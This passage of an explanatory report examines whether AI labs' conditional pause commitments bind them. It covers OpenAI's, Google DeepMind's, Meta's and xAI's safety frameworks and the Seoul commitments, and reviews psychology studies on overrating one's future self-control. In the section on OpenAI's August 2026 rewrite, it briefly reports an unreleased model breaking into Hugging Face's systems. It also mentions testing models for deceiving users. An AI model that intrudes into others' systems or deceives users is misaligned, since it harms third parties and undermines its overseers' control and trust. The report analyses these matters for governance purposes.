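# Overconfidence about future restraint in AI labs' promises to pause

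## What a conditional pause commitment is, and why its makers may overrate their restraint

A conditional pause commitment, also called an if-then commitment, is a promise by an artificial intelligence company to delay or stop the training or release of a model if a stated danger appears before stated protections are in place. Most of the companies that make such promises are frontier AI labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September of that year. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

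These policies, also called safety frameworks, share a vocabulary. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab's ordinary precautions no longer suffice. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Safeguards are the protections a lab must have ready at a threshold. Some stop users from getting dangerous help from the model, and others stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The trigger is the finding or event that requires the lab to begin its promised pause, usually a test result showing that a model has reached or is close to a threshold while the safeguards are unfinished.

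METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. One company, Cohere, had neither. Anthropic was among the eight, but it removed its promise to stop in February 2026.

### The if-then form

Under a conditional pause commitment, if a model has capability X, it must also have protections Y, and the developer will delay release or development for as long as it takes to put them in place. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and explained it to outsiders a year later in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company himself in January 2025, which matters when weighing his evidence about it.

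Karnofsky's worked example is chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and very few of those would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the protection that this scarcity provides. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant training. A model crosses the threshold if it can advise this person so well that the attempt has a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of ending in the release of a catastrophic weapon. A lab may then offer the model only if even a determined user couldn't get such advice from it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get the weights. A lab that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing further development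 at the first warning signs.

Nobody can run the decisive test, because it would require people to make weapons. Labs use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or sets of biology questions that are easier than the real job. A model that fails the easier questions is probably not much use to a terrorist, but if it passes, the lab is still unsure how dangerous it is. Anthropic met this problem in May 2025, when it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. So even when a trigger looks precise on paper, there can be a wide range of results for which somebody, usually a lab employee, has to judge whether it has been met.

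Conditional pause commitments were meant to prepare for risks that did not yet exist without slowing work that was still harmless. When the primer came out, Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably fell short of the weapons threshold. The promise could be acceptable both to people who expected dangerous models within a year, because they foresaw real precautions soon, and to people who expected none for decades, because they foresaw little expense beyond testing. It also gave a lab's engineers a goal to plan for. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to step up hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Regulators would also get a rule that companies had already tried.

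Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he wanted outside auditors and, eventually, regulation. He also accepted that early versions might include an escape clause, which lets a lab drop its requirements in stated circumstances, typically when a rival that has made no such promise is about to build something more capable.

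So many companies could agree because they gave up little by signing. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what a lab will do when keeping the commitment means giving up more.

### Ulysses and the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors into danger, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to resist when he tries to get free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) presents this as an extreme remedy for a common problem, a preference that reverses as temptation gets closer. A more ordinary case is the worker who sincerely plans to save for retirement but, each payday, prefers one last indulgence. The worker prefers the larger, later reward when both are far off, but switches to the smaller, earlier one when it is close.

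A lab makes its pause commitment before it has to keep it, while its current models are safe enough and the promise earns goodwill from staff, officials and the public. It has to keep the promise when it holds a model better than anything it sells, investors are waiting and competitors are close behind. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief among AI's builders that progress may soon demand a slowdown, but that no single lab can slow down on its own. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework able to throttle development, which would in effect bind every lab.

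One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the company's framework bound them to a mast. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it.

Unlike Ulysses, who could not reach his knots, a lab that may amend its own framework can release itself. Jon Elster, a political theorist who had written about self-binding for years, raises a further difficulty. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he reports a remark by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that political actors only ever want to tie other people's hands. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions, and he points out that Ulysses constrained his rowers too, by putting wax in their ears. Similarly, the staff who draft a lab's safety framework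 may be trying to bind colleagues who will later answer for revenue, and those colleagues may never have felt bound. Karnofsky's hope that voluntary policies would grow into regulation was likewise a hope of binding other companies.

### Why a sincere promise can still fail

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best to a party when they make it but not when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott shared the 2004 economics prize partly for their work on this problem. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) gives the example of a government that promises a tax cut to attract investment, then withdraws it to raise revenue once the factories are built. This can happen even if the government was sincere, because the promise no longer serves its purpose after the investment is made.

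The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin is unpleasant but does no lasting harm. You will have the money before it is time to drink, so by then you will have no reason to drink. Because you can foresee this, you will struggle to form the intention at all. A promise to pause partly resembles this case, because much of what it brings a lab (trust, recruits, perhaps lighter regulation) arrives before any pause does. Unlike drinking the toxin, a real pause has a benefit of its own, since it lowers the chance of disaster. But most of that benefit goes to people outside the lab, while the lab bears most of the burden.

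Two findings from psychology bear on whether people who promise restraint foresee how hard it will be to keep the promise. Restraint bias is the tendency to overestimate one's ability to resist an impulse. The four studies in *The Restraint Bias* also found that people with inflated confidence in their self-control exposed themselves to more temptation, and so gave in more. The hot-cold empathy gap is the failure, when calm, to predict how one will choose under hunger, fear, craving or pressure, and the reverse failure when in those states. Both findings concern individuals, and restraint bias concerns bodily urges in particular, so applying them to a board voting on a product launch requires separate evidence.

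The standard remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, place such devices on a scale from hard, with real penalties, to soft, where the only consequence of failure is psychological. A framework that a lab both publishes and enforces is near the soft end. Karnofsky says the original design relied on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards.

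Bryan and colleagues also give a small model that makes the possible failures easier to tell apart. Rachel is about to start a ten-mile training session and signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any of it. Write B for the benefit she sees in running and C for the cost, with a subscript 0 for her view at the door and 1 for her view on the road. At the door B₀ > C₀, so she wants to run. On the road B₁ < C₁, so without the contract she would walk. The contract keeps her running only if

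B₁ + 1000 > C₁.

If the penalty is too small, she walks and loses the money too. And a penalty large enough to work can still do harm, since the Rachel on the road may have the better information about what running costs her. (The Rachel at the door may simply have forgotten the pain.)

A lab's promise to pause is like Rachel's contract, with pausing in place of running and the lab's reputation in place of the $1,000. Rachel signs because she expects her resolve to weaken. If she were certain it would hold, she would see no use for the contract. A lab that is certain of its own resolve likewise sees little use for penalties or outside enforcers, so when that resolve fails, nobody has prepared for it.

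### Four reasons for a broken promise

If the condition for a pause is met and the lab carries on, any of four quite different things may have happened, and they all look the same to an outsider.

The makers of a pause commitment may have misjudged how willing they would be to stop. Even if the danger is the one they described and the competition is as fierce as they expected, they may find that they would rather continue. The remedy is to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did, by having someone remove the option to continue, penalize it, or give the decision to a person who isn't tempted.

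Circumstances may have changed, so that C is higher than anyone had reason to expect. Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise was of this type. Williams and Freund summarise it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as the claim that a lab that slows down while others do not will fall behind, and that less responsible developers may take the lead. Rules that cover all labs would help here, as would terms that specify in advance which changes release a lab from its promise. But the change may have been partly foreseeable. METR's first article on these policies, in 2023, already discussed cautious developers slowing down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that the poor outlook for regulation was not a very recent discovery. If the makers foresaw the pressure and believed they would withstand it, they misjudged their own will.

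A lab may also have learned something that changed its view of the promise itself. Karnofsky puts most weight on this explanation for the 2026 revision, which he describes as correcting design flaws. One flaw was that declaring a high threshold crossed would have triggered burdensome requirements, or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Stiffer penalties would strengthen that incentive. An amendment procedure with advance notice, published reasons and an outside reviewer helps, because people under pressure are good at finding new reasons to change a promise. Karnofsky grants that the worry about motivated reasoning is fair "as far as it goes", but he replies that rigid promises can also bind a company to things that turn out to be bad for safety.

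Alternatively, the makers may never have meant the promise to be binding. Karnofsky writes that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of the original effort, and that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. Critics in the LessWrong discussion answered that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes, and one said that people had made career decisions relying on the pause. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. A dispute like this calls for plainer wording, and for readers who don't treat what the text leaves open as promised. Devices for strengthening the will don't help with it.

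Of these failures, only misjudging one's own will to keep the promise counts as overconfidence. One company can contain several of the failures at once, with some staff who believed the promise was binding and some executives who saw it as a plan they could revise. Some outsiders were skeptical too. Williams and Freund say they already thought an actual pause was unlikely while the promise still stood.

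Anyone judging such a promise does best to start with its text, which shows whether the lab bound itself at all, then look at the evidence on how well people and organisations keep limits they set themselves, and then at what Anthropic and OpenAI did. An estimate of the chance of a pause is of little use without these, and anyone drafting a new promise needs that estimate to decide which terms to insist on.

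## Reading a commitment for what it binds the lab to do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework, runs to 21 pages. The instruction to stop training takes up a line or two in a table, which OpenAI repeats for each of three kinds of danger. How much that instruction requires depends on definitions, procedures and exceptions in the rest of the document. Seven questions help a reader collect the parts that matter:

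1. What is the trigger, and who measures it?
2. What happens when the measurement is unclear?
3. What must stop: training, use inside the company, or release?
4. Who decides?
5. What ends the pause?
6. What lets the lab out of the promise?
7. Who can change the text, and with what notice?

If a framework leaves a question unanswered, it is safest to assume that the lab will decide when the issue arises, under the pressure the promise was meant to withstand. A weak answer to one question can also undermine strong answers to others, as when a lab has a strict duty to stop training but can decline to run the test that would trigger it.

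It is easy to miss whether a commitment covers training, internal use or release. A lab that promises only to withhold a dangerous model from release can still continue development, use the model inside the company and have engineers build something stronger with it. Thieves can also copy the model's weights.

### "High" and "Critical" at OpenAI

The latest published version of OpenAI's framework appears to be version 2, dated April 15, 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI wrote it for disasters that would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

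Each area has two capability thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it introduces an unprecedented kind of danger. In biology, a High model gives real help to people with only a basic technical background who want to make a known weapon. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model is also Critical if it could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

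At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and it must protect the model from theft while developing it. These requirements can delay a release, but training can continue. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. It had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be when it published the framework, so the table requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

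The duties at High also vary by area. For cyberattacks, the table adds safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, it lists only security controls, although OpenAI's general rule about safeguards before release still applies.

The definition of a trigger can also affect its timing, as OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement shows. OpenAI would count a model as Critical if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if AI had produced a generation's worth of progress (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3) in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and had kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second criterion a lagging indicator. If it were the only sign to appear, the halt would begin months after the acceleration it was meant to guard against.

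### From a test result to a halt

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers, and it decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI has more discretion over testing during training. It tests a partly trained model if its own forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous before release. A halt in training may therefore depend on whether OpenAI chose to test the model.

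The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group weighs all the evidence, so even after a high score it can find that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert testers. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and it also requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will become Critical. But it sets no deadline for a deep dive and has no rule that an unclear result counts as crossing the threshold.

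In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Version 2 doesn't specify what to do when such abilities can't be ruled out, so OpenAI had to choose a response.

The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, but only the full board can reverse it. A halt therefore happens only if that person orders it or the board overrules them. Outside experts may test a model or give an opinion, but OpenAI chooses when to involve them.

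The framework is less clear about when a halt ends than about when it begins. The table allows development to resume once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, which it could do on paper. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that actually keep the risk from a Critical model low during development. The sensible reading combines the two, so OpenAI must write the standard and judge that it has met it. The framework sets no minimum length for a halt and requires no outside sign-off before work resumes. OpenAI's promise to publish its findings covers major releases and does not clearly extend to a restart of training.

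### If a rival goes first

Version 2 also contains an escape clause for cases where another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the world would then already be more dangerous, and that its own precautions could do less to reduce the danger. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

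These conditions rule out a silent retreat, but they leave OpenAI a lot of room. OpenAI compares the risk with that of a world the rival has already made more dangerous. Once one company is selling a model that helps people build weapons, a second such model adds less danger than the first did, so the condition is easiest to meet when the situation is already bad. The required level of protection also depends on the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 on a ten-point scale and a rival released a model with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival.

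The clause concerns safeguards, but it can also shorten a halt in training. At Critical, the halt lasts until the safeguards meet the required standard, and a lower standard is quicker to meet.

OpenAI's announcement was narrower than the clause. As quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), it described a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the clause also covers a rival that has only developed one. It is hard to see how OpenAI would rigorously confirm the abilities and safeguards of a model that a competitor has kept private.

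OpenAI also has its advisory group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when the group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release can therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review, seemingly without the public acknowledgement that the escape clause requires.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. It had recently disclosed that another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI gave no date for it, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

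OpenAI's publications in the meantime are consistent with version 2 still being in force. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, describes a framework still in development for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. That framework may turn out to be a separate document. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still sorts its tests by the same three areas and by High and Critical.

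In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical on September 1, before that update was made. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had only stated an expectation. But it had to decide what safeguards a Critical model needs when it already had such a model.

A reader also has to check which document a promise is in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate text with its own risk tiers and procedure for changes.

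### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published on April 17, 2026. Its triggers are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. The company's web page *Frontier safety* describes protocols for detecting when a model reaches such a level, preparing plans to reduce the risk, and involving outsiders "where required or appropriate". A plan could include a halt but doesn't have to, so a reader needs to find a sentence in which the company undertakes to stop something.

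An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version an improvement overall but found the governance section thin. It concluded that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind changes the text often, having released version 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025 and 3.0 in September 2025. Version 3.1 was the only one published without a press release.

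In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to "stop development" and implement the measures in a table if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. Meta published version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on April 8, 2026, and announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In the matching sentence of version 2, Meta promises only to implement the measures in the table. If Meta still has a duty to stop, that duty now has to come from the table.

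In both versions, the duty begins only when Meta *cannot* mitigate the risk, which is a narrower condition than *not yet* having mitigated it. A company that has a dangerous model and expects to finish its protections in six months could argue that the risk can be mitigated, so it may carry on. Under the usual if-then form, it would have to wait those six months.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, dates its newest framework June 30, 2026. xAI (2026) organises its testing around individual behaviours of a model, in three groups. They are its potential for abuse (for instance, how easily users can get around its restrictions), worrying tendencies such as deceiving the user, and abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as hacking. This tells a reader what xAI looks for. To work as a trigger, each behaviour also needs a level at which xAI must act, and to work as a pause commitment,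 the action has to include stopping.

It also matters whether a commitment's trigger depends on a model's behaviour or its abilities. A lab can make a model harder to abuse by training it to refuse harmful requests, but the model may be just as able as before, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. A trigger based on ability would still apply to that model, while one based on refusals might not.

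### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the oldest of these texts and make the broadest promise. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

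This commitment is stronger than many later frameworks on what must stop, since it covers development as well as release and makes no exception for reckless rivals. But each company sets its own thresholds, measures its own models and decides whether its protections are enough. The word "cannot" is as open to interpretation here as it is in Meta's framework. A company may also change its approach later if it publicly explains the change.

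The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, so the details were left to documents the companies wrote themselves. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) reaffirms the company's Seoul promises and cites its Preparedness Framework as its way of managing frontier risk. The Seoul text is still useful for judging changes to these frameworks. If a signatory removes a provision for halting development from its framework, readers can ask how it still intends to keep its Seoul promise.

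| Text | Latest version | Trigger | What the company undertakes to do | Who judges | Who changes the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 15, 2025 | High or Critical ability in three areas | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until it has specified safeguards | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Chief executive or delegate; review at least yearly |
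| Google DeepMind | April 17, 2026 | Critical Capability Levels | Detect the levels and plan how to reduce the risk | Mainly the company | The company; four versions since May 2024 |
| Meta | April 8, 2026 | Critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Implement a table of measures | The company | The company; review at least yearly |
| xAI | June 30, 2026 | Three groups of model behaviour | Test for the behaviours and mitigate them | The company | The company; it replaced its August 2025 text |
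| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Thresholds that each company sets | Not develop or deploy if it cannot keep risks below them | Each company | Each company may change its approach, with public reasons |

### "Will", "aim to" and "may"

The verb in a promise determines what would count as breaking it. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0 of its framework, it wrote that if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, "we aim to share information with appropriate government authorities". Keeping quiet would break a promise that said "will", but "aim to" only requires the company to have tried, which outsiders can hardly check. Google DeepMind also assesses the risk itself, and it aims to share information only where this would help the development of safe AI.

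The word "may" is weaker still, because it leaves a lab free not to act. In a framework it has since replaced, xAI (2025) outlined procedures that it "may utilize to manage and improve the safety of its AI models". xAI could not have breached that sentence, whether or not it used the procedures.

Even a promise that uses the word "will" binds a lab to little if its other terms are vague. OpenAI says it will not release a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI decides how much is sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic objected that the sections on safeguards contain nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

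A reader can test any sentence in a commitment by asking what evidence an outsider would need to prove that the company broke it. If no evidence would be enough, the sentence doesn't bind the company to do anything, however serious it sounds.

### Can a lab bind itself with a text it can amend?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each wrote their own framework, and each can rewrite it. Thomas Hobbes put the objection to such arrangements in *Leviathan* (1651), where he argued that whoever can bind can also release, so a person who is bound only to himself is not bound. On this view, a lab's promise doesn't change what it does when it reaches its trigger. Leaders who want to stop would have stopped without the promise, and leaders who want to continue can amend the text first and break no rule.

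Defenders of these texts can accept that a lab is able to release itself from a promise and still argue that it faces a penalty for doing so. A lab that has published a promise must break its word, invoke an exception or issue a weaker text, and anyone can compare that with what it wrote before. Without a published promise, outsiders may not recognise the lab's decision to carry on as a retreat. Anthropic had to defend itself in public when it dropped its promise to stop. Rachel knew that walking would cost her $1,000, but nobody knows in advance how large the penalty for a lab's retreat will be.

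Breaking a published commitment can also meet resistance inside the company. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a suspected violation, and staff can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. An employee who objects to a launch can then cite a published rule, which is easier than defending a personal opinion about the risk.

Weakening a commitment harms a lab less if few people notice, however. A new version that appears without a press release draws less attention. Meta presented its second version as "more rigorous", and readers would have to compare the two versions to see that Meta had removed "stop development" from the sentence about critical risk. Vague wording also reduces the harm, because nobody can show that a company has stopped aiming to do something. The harm is smaller too if several labs weaken their frameworks around the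 same time, because none of them stands out. Laws that require a lab to follow its published framework make the consequences of a breach more serious, but they may leave the lab free to amend the framework.

Hobbes's argument shows that these texts lack the force of a contract with somebody who can refuse to release the lab, but not that they have no effect. Fear of embarrassment could well make a lab accept a delay of a few weeks. If the delay is a year and a competitor is close behind, the lab may find it easier to publish a new version of its commitment and put up with the criticism than to wait.

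## How far people overrate their own future restraint

If a lab can rewrite its own framework, it will pause only if its leaders still choose to when the time comes. When they promise a pause, they are forecasting their own behaviour. Psychologists have tested such forecasts for decades by asking people what they will do and then watching what they do. Most people overestimate how well they will behave, but the size of the error varies widely, and some of the best-known results come from a few dozen students or smokers.

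### The restraint bias experiments

*The Restraint Bias* (Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, 2009) starts from the fact that people are calm most of the time. If calm people forget how strong an impulse feels, they will usually overrate their self-control and take too few precautions.

In their first study, on tiredness, 72 students at the University of Amsterdam memorised nine-digit numbers, some for about two minutes and the rest for about twenty. They then rated their control over mental fatigue and estimated how much of the next semester's studying they would leave until its last week. According to Nordgren's doctoral thesis, *Thinking about Feeling* (2007), the less tired students rated their control at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, and the tired students rated theirs at 5.1. The less tired students planned to leave 59 percent of their work to the last week, compared with 53 percent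 for the tired students. Nobody checked how much they actually left.

In the second study, the researchers offered people outside a cafeteria at lunchtime a choice of seven snacks. Anyone who brought their snack back uneaten a week later could keep it and get four euros, more than ten times the snack's value. All 79 people in the analysis said they intended to return the snack. Those on their way in, who were hungry, tended to pick their second or third favourite, while those on their way out tended to pick their first or second and rated their control over hunger more highly. A week later, 60 percent of the hungry group returned the snack, compared with 39 percent of the others. If hunger made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about 6 percent of the time, slightly above the 5 percent cutoff psychologists usually use.

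The same data also measure overconfidence more directly. All 79 people intended to return their snack, and 39 did. Some of the other 40 may not have given in to temptation, but simply forgotten or decided that four euros wasn't worth the trip.

The third study is the most useful because the researchers changed people's confidence and measured the effect. They gave 53 student smokers a sham test and told them, at random, that they had high or low control over their impulses. The smokers then had to watch the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking. They could keep a cigarette in another room, on the desk, in the hand or unlit in the mouth, with a larger prize for greater temptation (Scientific American, *Why We Return to Bad Habits*). Those told they had high control typically held the cigarette, while the others typically left it on the desk. About 33 percent of the first group smoked,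 against 11 percent of the second (Live Science, *Temptation Harder to Resist Than You Think, Study Suggests*).

If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly nine people against three. The confident smokers' risk may also have been worth taking on average, since two-thirds of them held out and won a larger prize. A lab that gets too close to a catastrophic capability can't count on good outcomes in other cases to make up for it.

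The last study followed 55 people recruited through a programme for quitting smoking, all of whom had gone at least three weeks without a cigarette (Jarrett 2009, *Step away from the cookie jar!*). The participants who were surest of their self-control did the least to avoid temptation. They were less likely to ask others not to smoke around them, and more likely to spend time with smokers and keep cigarettes nearby, according to National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb*. Four months later, more of them had relapsed than of the less confident participants. But the researchers measured confidence rather than assigning it, so the confident quitters may have differed in other ways, perhaps by being less bothered by the thought of smoking again.

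The four studies had 259 participants in total, most of them students. No direct replication seems to have appeared since, and other well-known effects in self-control research have shrunk on retesting, including the finding that exerting willpower uses it up. So the exact figures deserve little weight. The link between restraint and avoiding temptation has better support. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 32,049 reports that 559 people made during their daily lives. People high in self-control had fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals. They seem to succeed partly because they encounter less temptation, which the overconfident quitters did not take care to avoid.

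Nordgren's thesis also contains an experiment, not among the four published in 2009, on how people set penalties for themselves. Fifty-four men believed they could earn 500 euros in a fertility study by abstaining from sex and masturbation for three weeks. Each named a fee, between 0 and 30 euros, that he would pay if he signed up and then failed. Men who had just watched an erotic film named 7.63 euros on average, and men who had watched a fashion show named 5.37. Nordgren concedes that this doesn't show which group was right, since the aroused men may have underestimated their self-control and set a higher fee than they needed.

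### Predicting a craving while calm

The usual explanation for these results is the hot-cold empathy gap, which George Loewenstein described in 1996. On this account, people misjudge their restraint because they can remember that they were hungry, why, and whether it was worse than other times, but cannot bring back the feeling itself. A reminder doesn't seem to correct this. When Nordgren asked calm participants to make judgments as if they were in the aroused state, they still underestimated that state's influence.

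Michael Sayette and colleagues tested the idea on 98 smokers in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008). One group, while craving a cigarette, predicted how much they would value smoking when they craved one again at a second session. Another group made the same prediction while their craving was low. A third attended only a craving session, for comparison. Only the low-craving group underestimated how much they would value smoking. This matters for real attempts to quit because most smokers are not craving a cigarette when they decide to stop, as the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?* points out.

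Forecasts over years can be less accurate. Nordgren cites a 1994 survey of high school students in which 15 percent of those who smoked less than one cigarette a day expected to be smoking in five years, but 43 percent were still smoking five years later. Among pack-a-day smokers, 30 percent expected to be smoking and more than 70 percent were.

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) reports an experiment in which 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam ordered free snacks for the following week. They knew whether the snack would come just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. Among those ordering for late afternoon, 78 percent of people who were already hungry chose crisps, nuts or chocolate over fruit, compared with about 55 percent of people who had just eaten. When people who had just eaten ordered for after lunch, only 26 percent chose these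 snacks. People who had just eaten therefore allowed for some of their future hunger, but not all of it.

A week later the researchers pretended to have no record of the orders and let everyone choose again. Depending on the group, 62 to 82 percent of those who had ordered fruit now took something unhealthy. At most 8 percent switched the other way.

Read and van Leeuwen argue that this isn't a failure of self-knowledge, because people switched even when they were hungry on both occasions and could tell what they would want from what they already wanted. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know exactly how strong the desire is, and they ask their future selves for restraint that they won't practise today.

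A promise to pause can fail in the same way. A lab's leaders may accurately foresee the pressure to break the promise and sign anyway, because the difficulty of keeping it will fall to whoever is running the company in two years. A commitment device might help in that case, but better forecasting would not.

### Predicting one's own good conduct

Pausing is more like giving to charity than refusing a chocolate bar, because most of the benefit goes to other people. People also tend to overestimate how generous they will be. They commonly rate themselves as kinder than their peers, which cannot be true of most people, but this doesn't show whether they overrate themselves or underrate others. To find out, Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, compared people's predictions about themselves and about their peers with what people did.

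*The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports the results of several studies. In one, students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive and whether their peers would. In another, students predicted whether they would vote in a presidential election, and a fellow student who was given a few facts about each of them also made a prediction. The paper also reports the results of a cooperation game and of a later experiment in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces.

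| Situation | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up jigsaw pieces, alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping to pick up jigsaw pieces, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

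In every row, people predicted others' behaviour more accurately than their own. But their predictions about others were also too high, and far too high in the jigsaw experiment, so even people who think they are being cynical about others may be giving them too much credit.

The jigsaw experiment also suggests where the error comes from. People hesitate to help when others are standing by and doing nothing. The students expected the presence of such a group to lower other people's rate of helping by 22 percentage points, close to the actual 27, but they expected it to have no effect on their own. Dunning calls this misguided exceptionalism. People understand quite well how circumstances affect others, but they predict their own behaviour from their intentions.

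That affects whether people accept help. In another experiment Dunning describes, researchers offered participants a service that gave tips on saving money and monitored their spending. Participants thought it would do almost nothing for them because their success depended on how much they wanted to save. People who judged its effect on others expected it to raise the chance of staying within a budget by 17 percent. When the researchers assigned people to the service at random, the improvement was about 11 percent. Lab leaders who think like these participants would see why their competitors need outside monitoring but consider it unnecessary for their own lab.

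People can predict their own behaviour to some extent. Students who said they would vote were more likely to vote than those who said they wouldn't, with a correlation of 0.51 between prediction and action. Students predicting whether someone else would vote, from only five facts about that person, did nearly as well (0.48). The error also varies between cultures. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from Britain and other individualist countries gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted a week earlier, while children from Spain and other more collectivist countries gave about as many as they had predicted. In all these studies the stakes were small and people risked nothing by making a prediction, since nobody had published the predictions, hired staff because of them or repeated them to a legislature.

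### Whether experience corrects the error

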